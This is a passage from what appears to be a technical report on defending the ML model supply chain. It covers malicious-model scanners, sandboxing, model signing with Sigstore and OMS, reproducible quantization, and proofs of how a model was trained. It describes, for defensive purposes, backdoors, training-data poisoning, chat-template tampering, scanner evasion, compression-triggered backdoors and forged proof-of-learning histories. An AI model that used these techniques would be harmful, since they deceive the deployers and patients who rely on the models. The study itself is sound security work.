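Loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them from the surrounding software, so a detector needs to separate those calls from the ones the model file causes. An earlier tool, DynaHug, looked for unusual calls without separating the two. In Ali and Case's comparison, it flagged all 336 test files, including every harmless one.

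ModelShield compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is opening a file with login keys, reading it, connecting to an outside computer and sending data. The amount sent must roughly match the amount read, so a model that reads the file and sends data for unrelated reasons won't trigger an alert. Detection doesn't depend on which function the attacker used or how they compressed the file. In one test, ModelShield detected all 29 evasion methods, while none of the four static scanners caught them all.

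Ali and Case then compared the tools on PickleBall's test set and on 145,000 recently uploaded models from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

| Tool | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Of ModelShield's 41 finds | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) | 2.3 s |
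| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) | 0.07 s |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) | 0.06 s |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) | 2.5 s |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | – | – |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 | 12.3 s |

Comparing scanners on the 41 finds favors ModelShield, which discovered them all and so was bound to score perfectly. A fairer test used a sample of 10,000 models. The four static scanners together flagged 565 of them, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the other three, two crashed before the harmful code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

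ModelShield scored low on the test set, but 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran. Most of those 23 just printed a message. Of the other files it missed, one contained no attack and four were broken. Five more needed software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield detected them once it was. The last four were attacks on Windows, which ModelShield can't observe because it runs on Linux. Those four are the most worrying misses for a deployer with Windows computers.

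The tool would not have helped against the Mir2k models either. It does not support their format, GGUF, and the trojan would have stayed inactive anyway until a user ran the command. An attacker can also write code that waits for a certain date or input and so does nothing during a 12-second test.

One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, so a hub could check its new uploads with a modest number of machines. Ali and Case recommend using both static scanners, which can find code that never runs during a test, and observation, which can find code disguised in unfamiliar ways.

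### How common are malicious models?

The 41 malicious models were among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or 39 per 100,000. Düzgün's five models were among 3,273,389 repositories, or 0.15 per 100,000, about 250 times lower.

Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. Of ModelShield's 41 finds, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, such as "modelscan-bypass-timeit". These look like the work of security researchers testing scanners, and several often come from the same account. ModelShield is right to flag them because they run unauthorised commands, but people looking for a working model are unlikely to download them.

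Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One is the LQCTestingSpace model, and the other was disguised as an adapter, collected information about the user's machine and sent it to outside servers. Elsewhere they mention four real samples; the other two came from a later run, which continued until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164.

The studies also had different denominators. Düzgün was looking for malicious GGUF files, and Faisal reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained any. Five in 226,310 is 2.2 per 100,000, close to ModelShield's rate of 1.9 per 100,000 (two real-world cases in 105,000). The similarity may be a coincidence, since one or two more cases would change either rate considerably. ModelShield also examined new uploads over six weeks, while Düzgün examined everything online on a single day, after the hub had removed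 many older malicious models.

Finding no real cases on the other two hubs is weak evidence that they are safer. At a rate of two real cases per 100,000 models, the 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle would contain fewer than one on average.

### What a scanner's warning is worth

Because malicious files are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 files, 39 of them malicious, with a scanner that detects 93% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 36 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, and the 1% false-alarm rate is lower than any of the four static scanners achieved on the test set.

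| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 36 | 1,000 | 1,036 |
| No warning | 3 | 98,961 | 98,964 |
| Total | 39 | 99,961 | 100,000 |

Only 36 of the 1,036 warnings, or about one in 29, are correct. The proportion was lower in Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 models, where eight of 565 warnings, or about one in 71, were correct. If the hub counted only real malware, at two per 100,000, it would find about two cases among the thousand false alarms.

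Staff who have checked fifty harmless files in a row may start to ignore the warnings. A hub that blocked every flagged file would remove a thousand harmless models to stop 36 bad ones. So somebody has to check the reason for each warning. A pickle that runs an operating-system command deserves much more attention than a Keras model with some custom code.

In the example, a scan without a warning lowers the chance that a randomly chosen file is malicious from about one in 2,600 to one in 36,000. The lower figure assumes that the scanner works equally well against every attacker. Anyone can download the common scanners and adjust a malicious file until it passes, so the files that get through are likely to include the most carefully made ones. When ModelShield found the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanners had fully flagged only six of them and partly flagged one.

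### Loading a model in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. It can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. The clinic could run its model in a sandbox with no internet access and no stored passwords, where the program can read only the model and the notes it is processing. The code in the LQCTestingSpace model could still have run there, but it couldn't have connected to the attacker's server.

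If a model exists only as a pickle, the clinic can also use a sandbox to convert it, by opening the file there, saving the tensors as safetensors and deleting the original. The new file can't contain pickle instructions, though it keeps any backdoor in the weights.

The model's answers still have to leave the sandbox for the clinic to use them. If a template like Mir2k's puts a command at the top of a referral letter, a doctor could copy the command and run it on an unprotected computer. A template could also make the model give a wrong dose without any access to the computer.

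## What does a signature on a model prove?

Scanners and sandboxes can't show whether a model's files came from Qwen or from somebody using Qwen's name. A signature can, if the clinic knows whose signature to expect. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

### Signing a model with five files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it covers all of a model's files with a single signature. Suppose an imaginary developer called Northlab releases a model in five files. Its signing program does the following:

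1. It computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in a small separate file, usually called model.sig, which Northlab uploads with the model.

The manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 3f9a… |
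| generation_config.json | b210… |
| model.safetensors | 7ce4… |
| tokenizer.json | 91d8… |
| tokenizer_config.json (with the chat template) | e05b… |

To verify the model, the clinic's program checks the signature on the manifest and the identity of the signer. It then computes the hashes of the files on the clinic's own disk and compares them with those listed in the manifest. Verification succeeds only if they all match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. Verification failed after a single settings file, config.json, was deleted.

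The signature is "detached", meaning it is stored in its own file and does not change the model's files, so it works with any serialization format.

Northlab could also have computed one hash over everything. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises against that for all but small models. Its reasons are that separate hashes let a computer process several files at the same time and let users verify just the files they need. If a repository offers the same weights as safetensors and as a pickle, the clinic can download and check the safetensors version alone.

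Red Hat points out that signing each file separately would let people mix files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old tokenizer. Every signature would be valid, but the model might not work properly. A single signature over the whole list prevents this.

Hashing takes up almost all of the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who wrote the signing software, timed it on a server with 240 GB of memory. The 30 GB repository of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about one second to hash, and the 2.3 TB repository of the 405-billion-weight version took 32 minutes. The smaller model was so fast partly because its files fitted in the server's memory. Signing added about half a second, and checking a signature added about six milliseconds. If the clinic's disk reads 500 MB per second, hashing Qwen3-8B's 16.4 GB would take about 33 seconds.

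An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash displayed there. The intruder can also write a new manifest, but can't sign it as Northlab.

### Long-lived keys and ten-minute keys

Traditionally, a publisher creates one pair of keys and uses it for years. The user has to obtain the public key only once, but the publisher has to keep the private key secret the whole time. A thief who copies it can sign models on any computer, and the publisher may never find out.

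Users also have to get the public key from a safe source. Nvidia publishes a certificate containing its key, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from an NGC web address. NGC is also the catalogue that supplies the models, so an intruder who controlled all of it could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Someone who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change, but a new user would not.

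Sigstore, the system that Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend, removes the need to guard a key. An employee of Northlab logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to that account. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and no longer needs the private key.

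Users can still verify the model years later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher uploads the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model. The entry has a timestamp, so the user's program can confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

With Sigstore, a thief needs access to Northlab's account instead of its signing key. Companies have more practice protecting accounts than signing keys, for example by requiring a second device at login, but thieves still often break into accounts. Users also have to trust the account provider, the certificate authority and the log.

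### What the public log adds

Sigstore's log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The log ensures this by combining the hashes of its entries in pairs. With eight entries, the eight hashes become four, then two, then a single "root". To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user's program combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root.

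Such a proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log with *n* entries, or about 30 for a billion entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had saved enough of the earlier log could detect the change.

The idea comes from web security. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to keep one secret.

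Northlab can use Sigstore's log in the same way. If it finds a signature from its account that nobody at the company remembers making, a thief or a dishonest employee has signed something. An attacker who used Northlab's identity to sign an altered model for the clinic alone would also have to record the signature in the log, where Northlab could see it.

Someone has to check the log, though. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch for their own identity in it, and mentions a monitoring program that was still in development. The log also won't show that an intruder has replaced files on a hub without signing them. Users would learn of that when verification fails on their computers.

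The log doesn't record where a user got the files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap, since the same signature is valid for copies on two different hubs. For the clinic, this is mostly convenient, because it can get the model from a mirror without having to trust the mirror.

Signing with an account makes the account's identity permanently public, so a volunteer who compresses models under a pseudonym may prefer to sign with a key.

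### Six ways to receive the wrong model

Suppose Northlab signs its five files with the account release@northlab.example, and the clinic tells its program to accept only that account.

| What happened | What verification reports | What else could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A byte of model.safetensors changed in transit | failure | – |
| An intruder on the hub added a sixth file | failure, unless the clinic chose to ignore unlisted files | comparing the folder with the manifest |
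| An impostor signed a fake with release@north-lab.example | failure, or success if the clinic entered the impostor's address | getting Northlab's address from another source |
| A thief signed an altered model with Northlab's account | success | an unexpected entry in the log |
| A volunteer compressed the model | failure, or success under the volunteer's identity if the volunteer signed it | repeating the compression |
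| Northlab planted a backdoor | success | examining the model's behaviour |

The message "Verification succeeded" is the same for an honest release, a thief's version and a model with a backdoor from its own publisher.

Suppose an intruder adds a sixth file, containing Python code, to a signed model's original five. The five files still match the signed manifest, but the complete folder doesn't. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure before verifying that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore files that aren't in the manifest. This helps users who keep notes in the model's folder, but it would also let the folder pass verification with the intruder's code in it.

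If a signed manifest lists only the weights, an attacker can change the chat template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some of the files and treat templates and settings as things users may edit. Signing and checking the whole package would block the attack the paper describes.

The impostor owns the lookalike address release@north-lab.example, so Sigstore correctly issues a certificate for it. If the clinic copies the expected address from the impostor's page, every check will pass. Northlab won't find the fake by searching the log for its own address.

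Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. If Northlab's signing account is separate from its hub account, a thief with one of its hub tokens can replace the model but can't sign the replacement. But if the hub automatically signs every upload on the uploader's behalf, the thief's replacement gets a valid signature too. Automatic signing is easier for publishers, so there is a trade-off between having more signed models and having signatures that protect against a stolen hub account.

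### The argument for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues begin by pointing out that users have to trust a model's description, even though nothing stops the publisher from lying in it. They note that attackers have tampered with ordinary software at every stage from writing to delivery, and they list similar incidents involving models, including malware on hubs, accounts that imitate well-known companies, and an intern whom ByteDance reportedly fired for interfering with a training run.

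They doubt that technology can prevent such attacks, because many rely on deceiving people or on problems that security experts have failed to solve for decades. They therefore aim to make tampering detectable, as Certificate Transparency did for websites.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also address the objection that model software changes too quickly for a common solution. They respond that hubs can sign a model when its publisher uploads it, so the many programs for training models needn't change. Their timings largely rule out a second objection, that signing takes too long.

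Experience supports making signatures automatic. Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of models had signed commits in the studies the paper cites. PyPI, the catalogue of Python packages, removed a similar option in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures were impossible to verify.

The argument is convincing when an attacker replaces a genuine publisher's files, but weaker for impostors, who caused most of the Hugging Face incidents described earlier. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models uploaded their own files from their own accounts and could have signed them. Signatures would have helped only users who knew which account Qwen signs with, or who knew that Qwen signs everything and noticed that a signature was missing.

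The paper itself acknowledges that a signature alone reveals nothing about what a model does or how its publisher made it. CoSAI wants to extend signing to cover these too. Its plan, approved in September 2025, has three levels:

| Level | What publishers sign | What the clinic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | the finished files | whether Northlab released these files |
| Chained signatures | also the links between a model and the models it came from | which signed model a compressed copy claims as its parent |
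| Structured attestations | also statements about training, tests and compliance | whether a model meets the clinic's own rules, using an automatic check |

At the highest level, the clinic's server could refuse any model without a signed test result from an organisation the clinic trusts. The result could still be false. CoSAI responds that the signature shows who made the claim, so users can stop trusting that party if it lied. This gives a company like IBM a strong reason to be honest, but gives a much weaker one to someone who can open another account the next day.

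CoSAI also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Nvidia signs its models just before publication, so checking its signatures wouldn't reveal changes made between training and signing.

Signing would protect the clinic from a malicious distributor altering a model only if the clinic refused unsigned models from Northlab. Otherwise, a hub could change the weights and delete model.sig. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" this risk is therefore too strong.

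### Who signs, and who checks?

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and these models carry a "Signed" badge on the website. The badge helps users find signed models, but anyone who controls the website can display it. To check the files, users have to run the verification program themselves.

Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (30 October 2025) that it had introduced signing for all of its Command language models on Hugging Face. IBM has released signatures for Granite models, partly to get feedback from users.

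Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype in which publishers upload models as usual. The hub obtains a short-lived certificate for the uploader's Kaggle identity, signs the model, verifies the signature and displays the result. Access rules determine who can sign for an organisation. Users can also download the signature and check it independently. The case study describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment, so it isn't evidence that every Kaggle model has a signature.

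Nobody seems to have published how many models have OMS signatures or how many users verify them. The figure of less than 2% is for Hugging Face's older method and predates OMS. Checking is probably rarer than signing, since Nguyen and colleagues found no signature checks in common loading patterns. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that publishers have begun to sign, but that verification during download is still manual.

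Companies that use Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, can automate that step. Sigstore has a Kubernetes add-on that checks a model's signature before the program using the model starts, and Red Hat includes it in one of its products. A clinic with a single server could do much the same with a short script that launches the model only if it passes verification.

Customers who never receive a model's files can't verify its signature. If the clinic sends its notes to a model on a vendor's server, the vendor can check the signature, but the clinic can't tell which model wrote a particular letter. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif says no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version, and proposes a system that would.

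### Finding the right identity

To verify a Sigstore signature, the clinic has to enter the publisher's account and the provider that manages it. The clinic can't determine from the signature whether that account belongs to the company it has in mind.

IBM handles this by publishing the exact address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, in its instructions. Many users will recognise the domain as IBM's. The same instructions also give the address in all lower case, which could make a careful user wonder whether capitalisation matters.

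The clinic should get the address from somewhere an intruder on the hub can't change, such as the publisher's own website or a contract. It can then save the address and use it to check later releases. If a later release has a different signer, the clinic should ask the publisher why before installing it. Publishers sometimes change accounts for ordinary reasons, so they should announce the new identity in advance, ideally in a statement signed with the old one.

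### Withdrawing a bad release

Suppose Northlab discovers that version 1 of its model has a dangerous fault and releases version 2. The signature on version 1 remains valid, because Northlab signed those files. Deleting version 1 from the hub doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and nobody can remove the entry from the log.

Short-lived certificates don't solve this. A leaked key stops being useful within minutes, so there is little need to cancel its certificate, but anything signed during those minutes still passes verification. If a thief used Northlab's account for one afternoon, changing the password would prevent new signatures but leave the thief's earlier ones valid.

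Northlab could revoke a long-lived key by announcing that users should no longer trust it. Unless users had reliable evidence of when Northlab signed each model, this would also invalidate the signatures on its good models, and Northlab would have to sign them again.

An intruder could also offer version 1 with its genuine signature in place of version 2, as with apps that download their own models. The basic OMS manifest lists files and hashes, and the clinic can't tell from it whether a newer release exists.

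Northlab therefore needs a separate, signed list of withdrawn releases, identified by their hashes. The clinic's program would have to fetch a recent copy and refuse to load any release on it. Since verification can work offline, a clinic that never checks the list could keep loading version 1 for years and receive a success message each time.

### Compressed copies

The clinic plans to run a 4-bit model, and Northlab's signature covers only the full-precision files. A volunteer who compresses the model can sign the result, but that signature shows who made the copy, not whether it is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor.

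One solution is to repeat the compression and compare hashes. The compressed file depends on more than the weights:

compressed file = *T*(weights, recipe, calibration data, other files; software environment),

where *T* is the compression program. The recipe sets the precision of each part of the model, and the calibration data record which weights matter most on sample text. If all the inputs are the same, an honest copy should be identical, bit for bit.

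Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. In 148 cases, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but details of the software environment were missing. Only 19 model descriptions named the version of the compression software.

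Those details matter because of rounding. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice, depending on the processor and how the program was compiled. A tiny difference in the result can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories by the same volunteer. Using only the descriptions and the published inputs, they reproduced one. When they also used the exact recipe, read from the finished files, and the right rounding setting, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor.

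The zero out of 198 result therefore shows poor record-keeping, not that the copies are impossible to check. The test's design also partly explains the result, because GGUF has no standard field for the software environment. The team could reproduce at least three of the 198 files it had scored by trying likely settings. All the repositories in its main trial came from one volunteer who publishes unusually full information, so files from other repositories may be harder to reproduce.

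Publishers could fix much of this easily. In one experiment, turning off the one-step calculation gave identical files on both types of processor for all four compression types, and any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. Publishers would also have to release the calibration data. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this data for one model from the same sample text, small differences in the result changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the compressed file.

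An exact match shows that the volunteer compressed the stated inputs honestly. It doesn't show that the inputs are safe, because an attacker can design a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. Repeating the compression would then reproduce the harmful result.

It would be simpler for the clinic to verify Northlab's full-precision model and compress it on its own server. The standard software can compress the model on an ordinary processor, so the modest graphics card is no obstacle. The clinic then doesn't have to trust a volunteer, although it still has to trust the compression software.

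### What if the signature method has a weakness?

By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. The model-signing software hashes files with SHA-256 or BLAKE2. Publishers who use their own keys may choose another signature method.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms in the statement, but said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break ECDSA.

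The clinic therefore can't tell from the statement whether model signatures are affected, but it would be sensible to plan for a change of method. Someone who could forge signatures could make an altered model pass verification without stealing a key or an account. Deleting the private key after ten minutes wouldn't help, because a forger would work from the public key. Sigstore's certificate authority and log also rely on signatures, so they would need new methods too.

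Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Three days before they announced this, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses being able to replace an algorithm quickly more than trusting any particular one. Newer methods can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected.

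A model's detached signature is fairly easy to replace. Northlab can sign the same files with a new method and upload another small signature file, without changing the 16 GB of weights. It should do so while users still trust the old signature, because afterwards they would need other evidence of which files were genuine. The clinic can prepare by verifying its models now and keeping the manifests, with the date of each check, somewhere the hub can't change them.

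## How could a developer prove how a model was trained?

Northlab, the imaginary developer, has signed its model, so the clinic knows who released it. Suppose Northlab also says it made the model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 licensed medical letters and nothing else. The signature is no evidence for this claim, and the weights offer little. In October 2023, Google compared searching a finished model for planted behaviour to taking a program apart to look for malware, and argued that users need to know how the model was made.

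"Nothing else" is the hardest part to prove, because Northlab has to account for every change to the weights between Qwen's release and its own. The methods differ mainly in whom the clinic has to trust.

### Model cards and bills of materials

The easiest evidence to produce is a document that Northlab writes itself. A model card is written for people and describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. An AI bill of materials is an inventory that software can read. Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both originally listed the components of ordinary software and later added entries for models and datasets.

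Northlab's bill of materials could list the hash of each file, Qwen3-8B as the base model, and the letters with their licence. If researchers later found a fault in Qwen3-8B, a hospital with 200 models could search its inventories and find Northlab's model in seconds.

The clinic has to trust Northlab for every entry, even if the document is signed. A dishonest developer could leave out a second dataset, and an honest one may not know where a supplier really got its letters.

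### Build records from the training platform

A training record is harder to falsify if the system that runs the training writes it. Software companies already have their build platforms, which turn source code into finished programs, record how each program was built. Google proposed treating training as a build and the training data as one of its inputs.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for what a build record contains and how well the platform must protect it. The records usually follow the format of in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. Northlab's record might look like this:

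| Entry | Northlab's record |
|---|---|
| Output | the hash of each of the five model files |
| Kind of build | fine-tuning |
| Parameters | the training script's commit hash, the learning rate, the number of passes |
| Inputs | the hashes of Qwen3-8B's files, the archive of letters and the software packages |
| Builder | the identity of the training platform |
| Run | the start time, end time and run number |

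The platform signs the record. At SLSA's higher levels, the people who start a training run can't access the signing key, so a Northlab employee can't forge a record for a model trained elsewhere. In-toto can also connect several steps. Northlab would list the steps in advance (cleaning the letters, training the model, compressing it) and state who must sign the record of each. The clinic could then check that the output of each step has the same hash as the input of the next.

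But a platform can accurately record an input that isn't what the developer says it is. Suppose someone adds 250 poisoned letters to the archive the evening before training. The platform computes the hash of the archive it receives, so the record is accurate and the signature is valid. The record would also be accurate if Northlab had copied the letters from the web and named the file "licensed-letters". A training script might also download more data during the run, and SLSA requires only a best effort at listing all the inputs. So the record doesn't prove that the model was trained on the listed data and nothing else.

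The clinic also has to trust whoever operates the platform. That is reasonable if the operator is an independent cloud company, but less so if it is Northlab.

Build records are most useful when everyone is honest and something has gone wrong. In Google's example, a training library has a vulnerability, and a developer could use the records to quickly identify the models it needs to retrain.

Adoption has been slow. In 2023, the ready-made SLSA platforms suited only training that didn't need graphics cards, and Google's own tools offered experimental support for smaller models. In 2025, CoSAI still listed signed training records as a future feature of OpenSSF's model-signing software.

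### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. It can produce evidence about a training run as follows:

1. The processor loads the training program into the protected area and computes its hash, called a measurement.
2. It signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker built in.
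3. The clinic checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected.

If the program also hashes its input and output files and adds those hashes to the signed report, the clinic has evidence that this program turned these inputs into this model. The clinic no longer has to trust the people who operate the machine, but it still needs someone to read the program. A poisoned archive would also get a valid report.

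Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, call it impractical to train large models inside protected hardware, because the memory is too small and many of the chips used for training lack such protection. Their system, AFTUNE, trains models on ordinary graphics cards and uses a protected processor for spot checks afterwards.

AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, such as four layers of the network over three training steps. The company that runs the training stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the client, so it can't change the numbers later. The client then picks blocks at random, and the protected processor recomputes them.

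*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that this added 11–36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, it took 179–304 GB of storage per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, Northlab's 50,000 letters would need between 4 and 7.5 TB, though its model is smaller and should need less.

If a fraction *f* of the blocks is false and the client checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

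1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the blocks were false, 300 spot checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one block in 10,000 were false, the chance would drop to 3%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a company that skips half the data to save money, but they would probably miss a single deliberate change to the weights.

Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on the protected hardware. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that the evidence is only as good as the chip's isolation and its resistance to leaks through side channels, such as timing. They cite recent work that found weaknesses when AI programs run in such hardware. This is a serious concern because the company under suspicion usually has the machine in its own building.

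### Repeating parts of the training

The clinic doesn't have to trust a chip maker if somebody it trusts can repeat the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this without repeating all of it. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records which examples it used in each step, their hashes and the settings. A verifier then does the following:

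1. It loads the developer's checkpoint *W*<sub>*t*</sub>.
2. It repeats the next *k* steps with the same examples and settings, and arrives at weights *W*′<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>.
3. It measures the distance *d* between these weights and the developer's next checkpoint, and accepts the segment if *d*(*W*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>, *W*′<sub>*t*+*k*</sub>) < *δ*.

To save time, the verifier checks only the segments in which the weights changed most. It also has to check the starting point, or a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present those steps as the whole history. Northlab can start from Qwen3-8B's published files, whose hashes anyone can compare. The Qwen team's training of that model would need a separate proof.

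The threshold *δ* can't be zero, because the order in which graphics cards add numbers affects the rounding and can vary between chips and even between runs. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the small numbers first, 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004), gives 1.01.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. On their scale, 0 means identical weights and 1 means weights as different as those of two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave a difference of 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave 0.955. The segments therefore have to be short, and *δ* has to be larger than the rounding error but far below 1.

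A forger can exploit that tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a paper that shares several authors with the original proposal, showed how someone with only the finished weights could invent a training history for them. The forger makes up a series of checkpoints that approach the finished weights in very small steps. If *g* is the change the forger claims for a segment and *g*′ is the change the verifier gets by repeating it, then

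‖*g* − *g*′‖ ≤ ‖*g*‖ + ‖*g*′‖.

When both changes are tiny compared with *δ*, their difference is also below *δ*, so the verifier accepts the segment although no training took place. The forgery took almost no computation compared with real training, and it passed even when the verifier checked every segment. If the verifier checked only the segments with the largest changes, a forger could also pass by doing honest training for just those segments.

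Lowering *δ* would stop some forgeries but also reject honest developers. Fang and colleagues suggest making *δ* proportional to the size of each change, which blocked every attack known at the time. They couldn't prove that this rule is safe, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors develop during training. It is also unknown whether someone with the finished weights could find a genuinely valid path to them using less computation than training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed forgery-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved.

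### Checking the data and the gradients

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check a developer's claims about its training data. It relies on the fact that a model does unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen. If Northlab says it trained on certain letters between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should do noticeably better on them. The developer also has to commit to its random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient data order afterwards. The method caught all the proof-of-learning forgeries known at the time. It gives stronger evidence that the developer used the listed letters than that it used no others.

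Su and colleagues compare gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, instead of the weights. They first ran honest training on different graphics cards to measure how much the gradients normally differ, and set the allowed difference accordingly. They compare the whole range of differences because an average can hide a large change to a few weights.

The developer publishes hashes of its records before anyone chooses which segments to check. A committee then reruns randomly selected segments, and the developer loses a deposit if any fail. The researchers tested five kinds of cheating, including one by an attacker who knew the limits and tried to stay within them. None succeeded against this method, but the original proof-of-learning, the method of Choi and colleagues, and one other method each failed in at least one setting. In a test with a Qwen3 model, the checks added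 14.3% to the computation.

OVIG isn't designed to detect cheating that leaves the gradients within the normal range. It also relies on a majority of the committee being honest. For medical letters, the bigger obstacle may be that the committee needs the data to repeat the training, and OVIG doesn't keep that data private during a dispute.

### Training that repeats to the last bit

If two honest runs always gave exactly the same weights, *δ* could be zero. The verifier would only have to compare hashes, and a forger would have no tolerance to exploit.

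Repeating a training run exactly is difficult. PyTorch has settings that make some operations run in a fixed order. In the 2021 ResNet-20 experiment, these settings reduced the difference over a full run from 0.955 to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. With ResNet-50, a larger classifier, they didn't reduce the difference.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated training exactly across three types of Nvidia card, for models of up to 117 million weights. In their method, the developer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the verifier can do the same. But in Su and colleagues' comparison, one method of exact repetition added about 68% to the computation needed for training, 4.75 times as much as OVIG added.

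Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. In Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues (2025), several companies run the same training. If their results differ, a referee looks for the point where they diverge and recomputes only a small part. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as one of the companies is honest, although the client has to pay for the training more than once.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

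With a zero-knowledge proof, Northlab could convince the clinic that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the letters. Northlab first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the letters and the weights much as a hash does. It then writes each training step as a large set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If any equation is false, Northlab will almost certainly fail a challenge.

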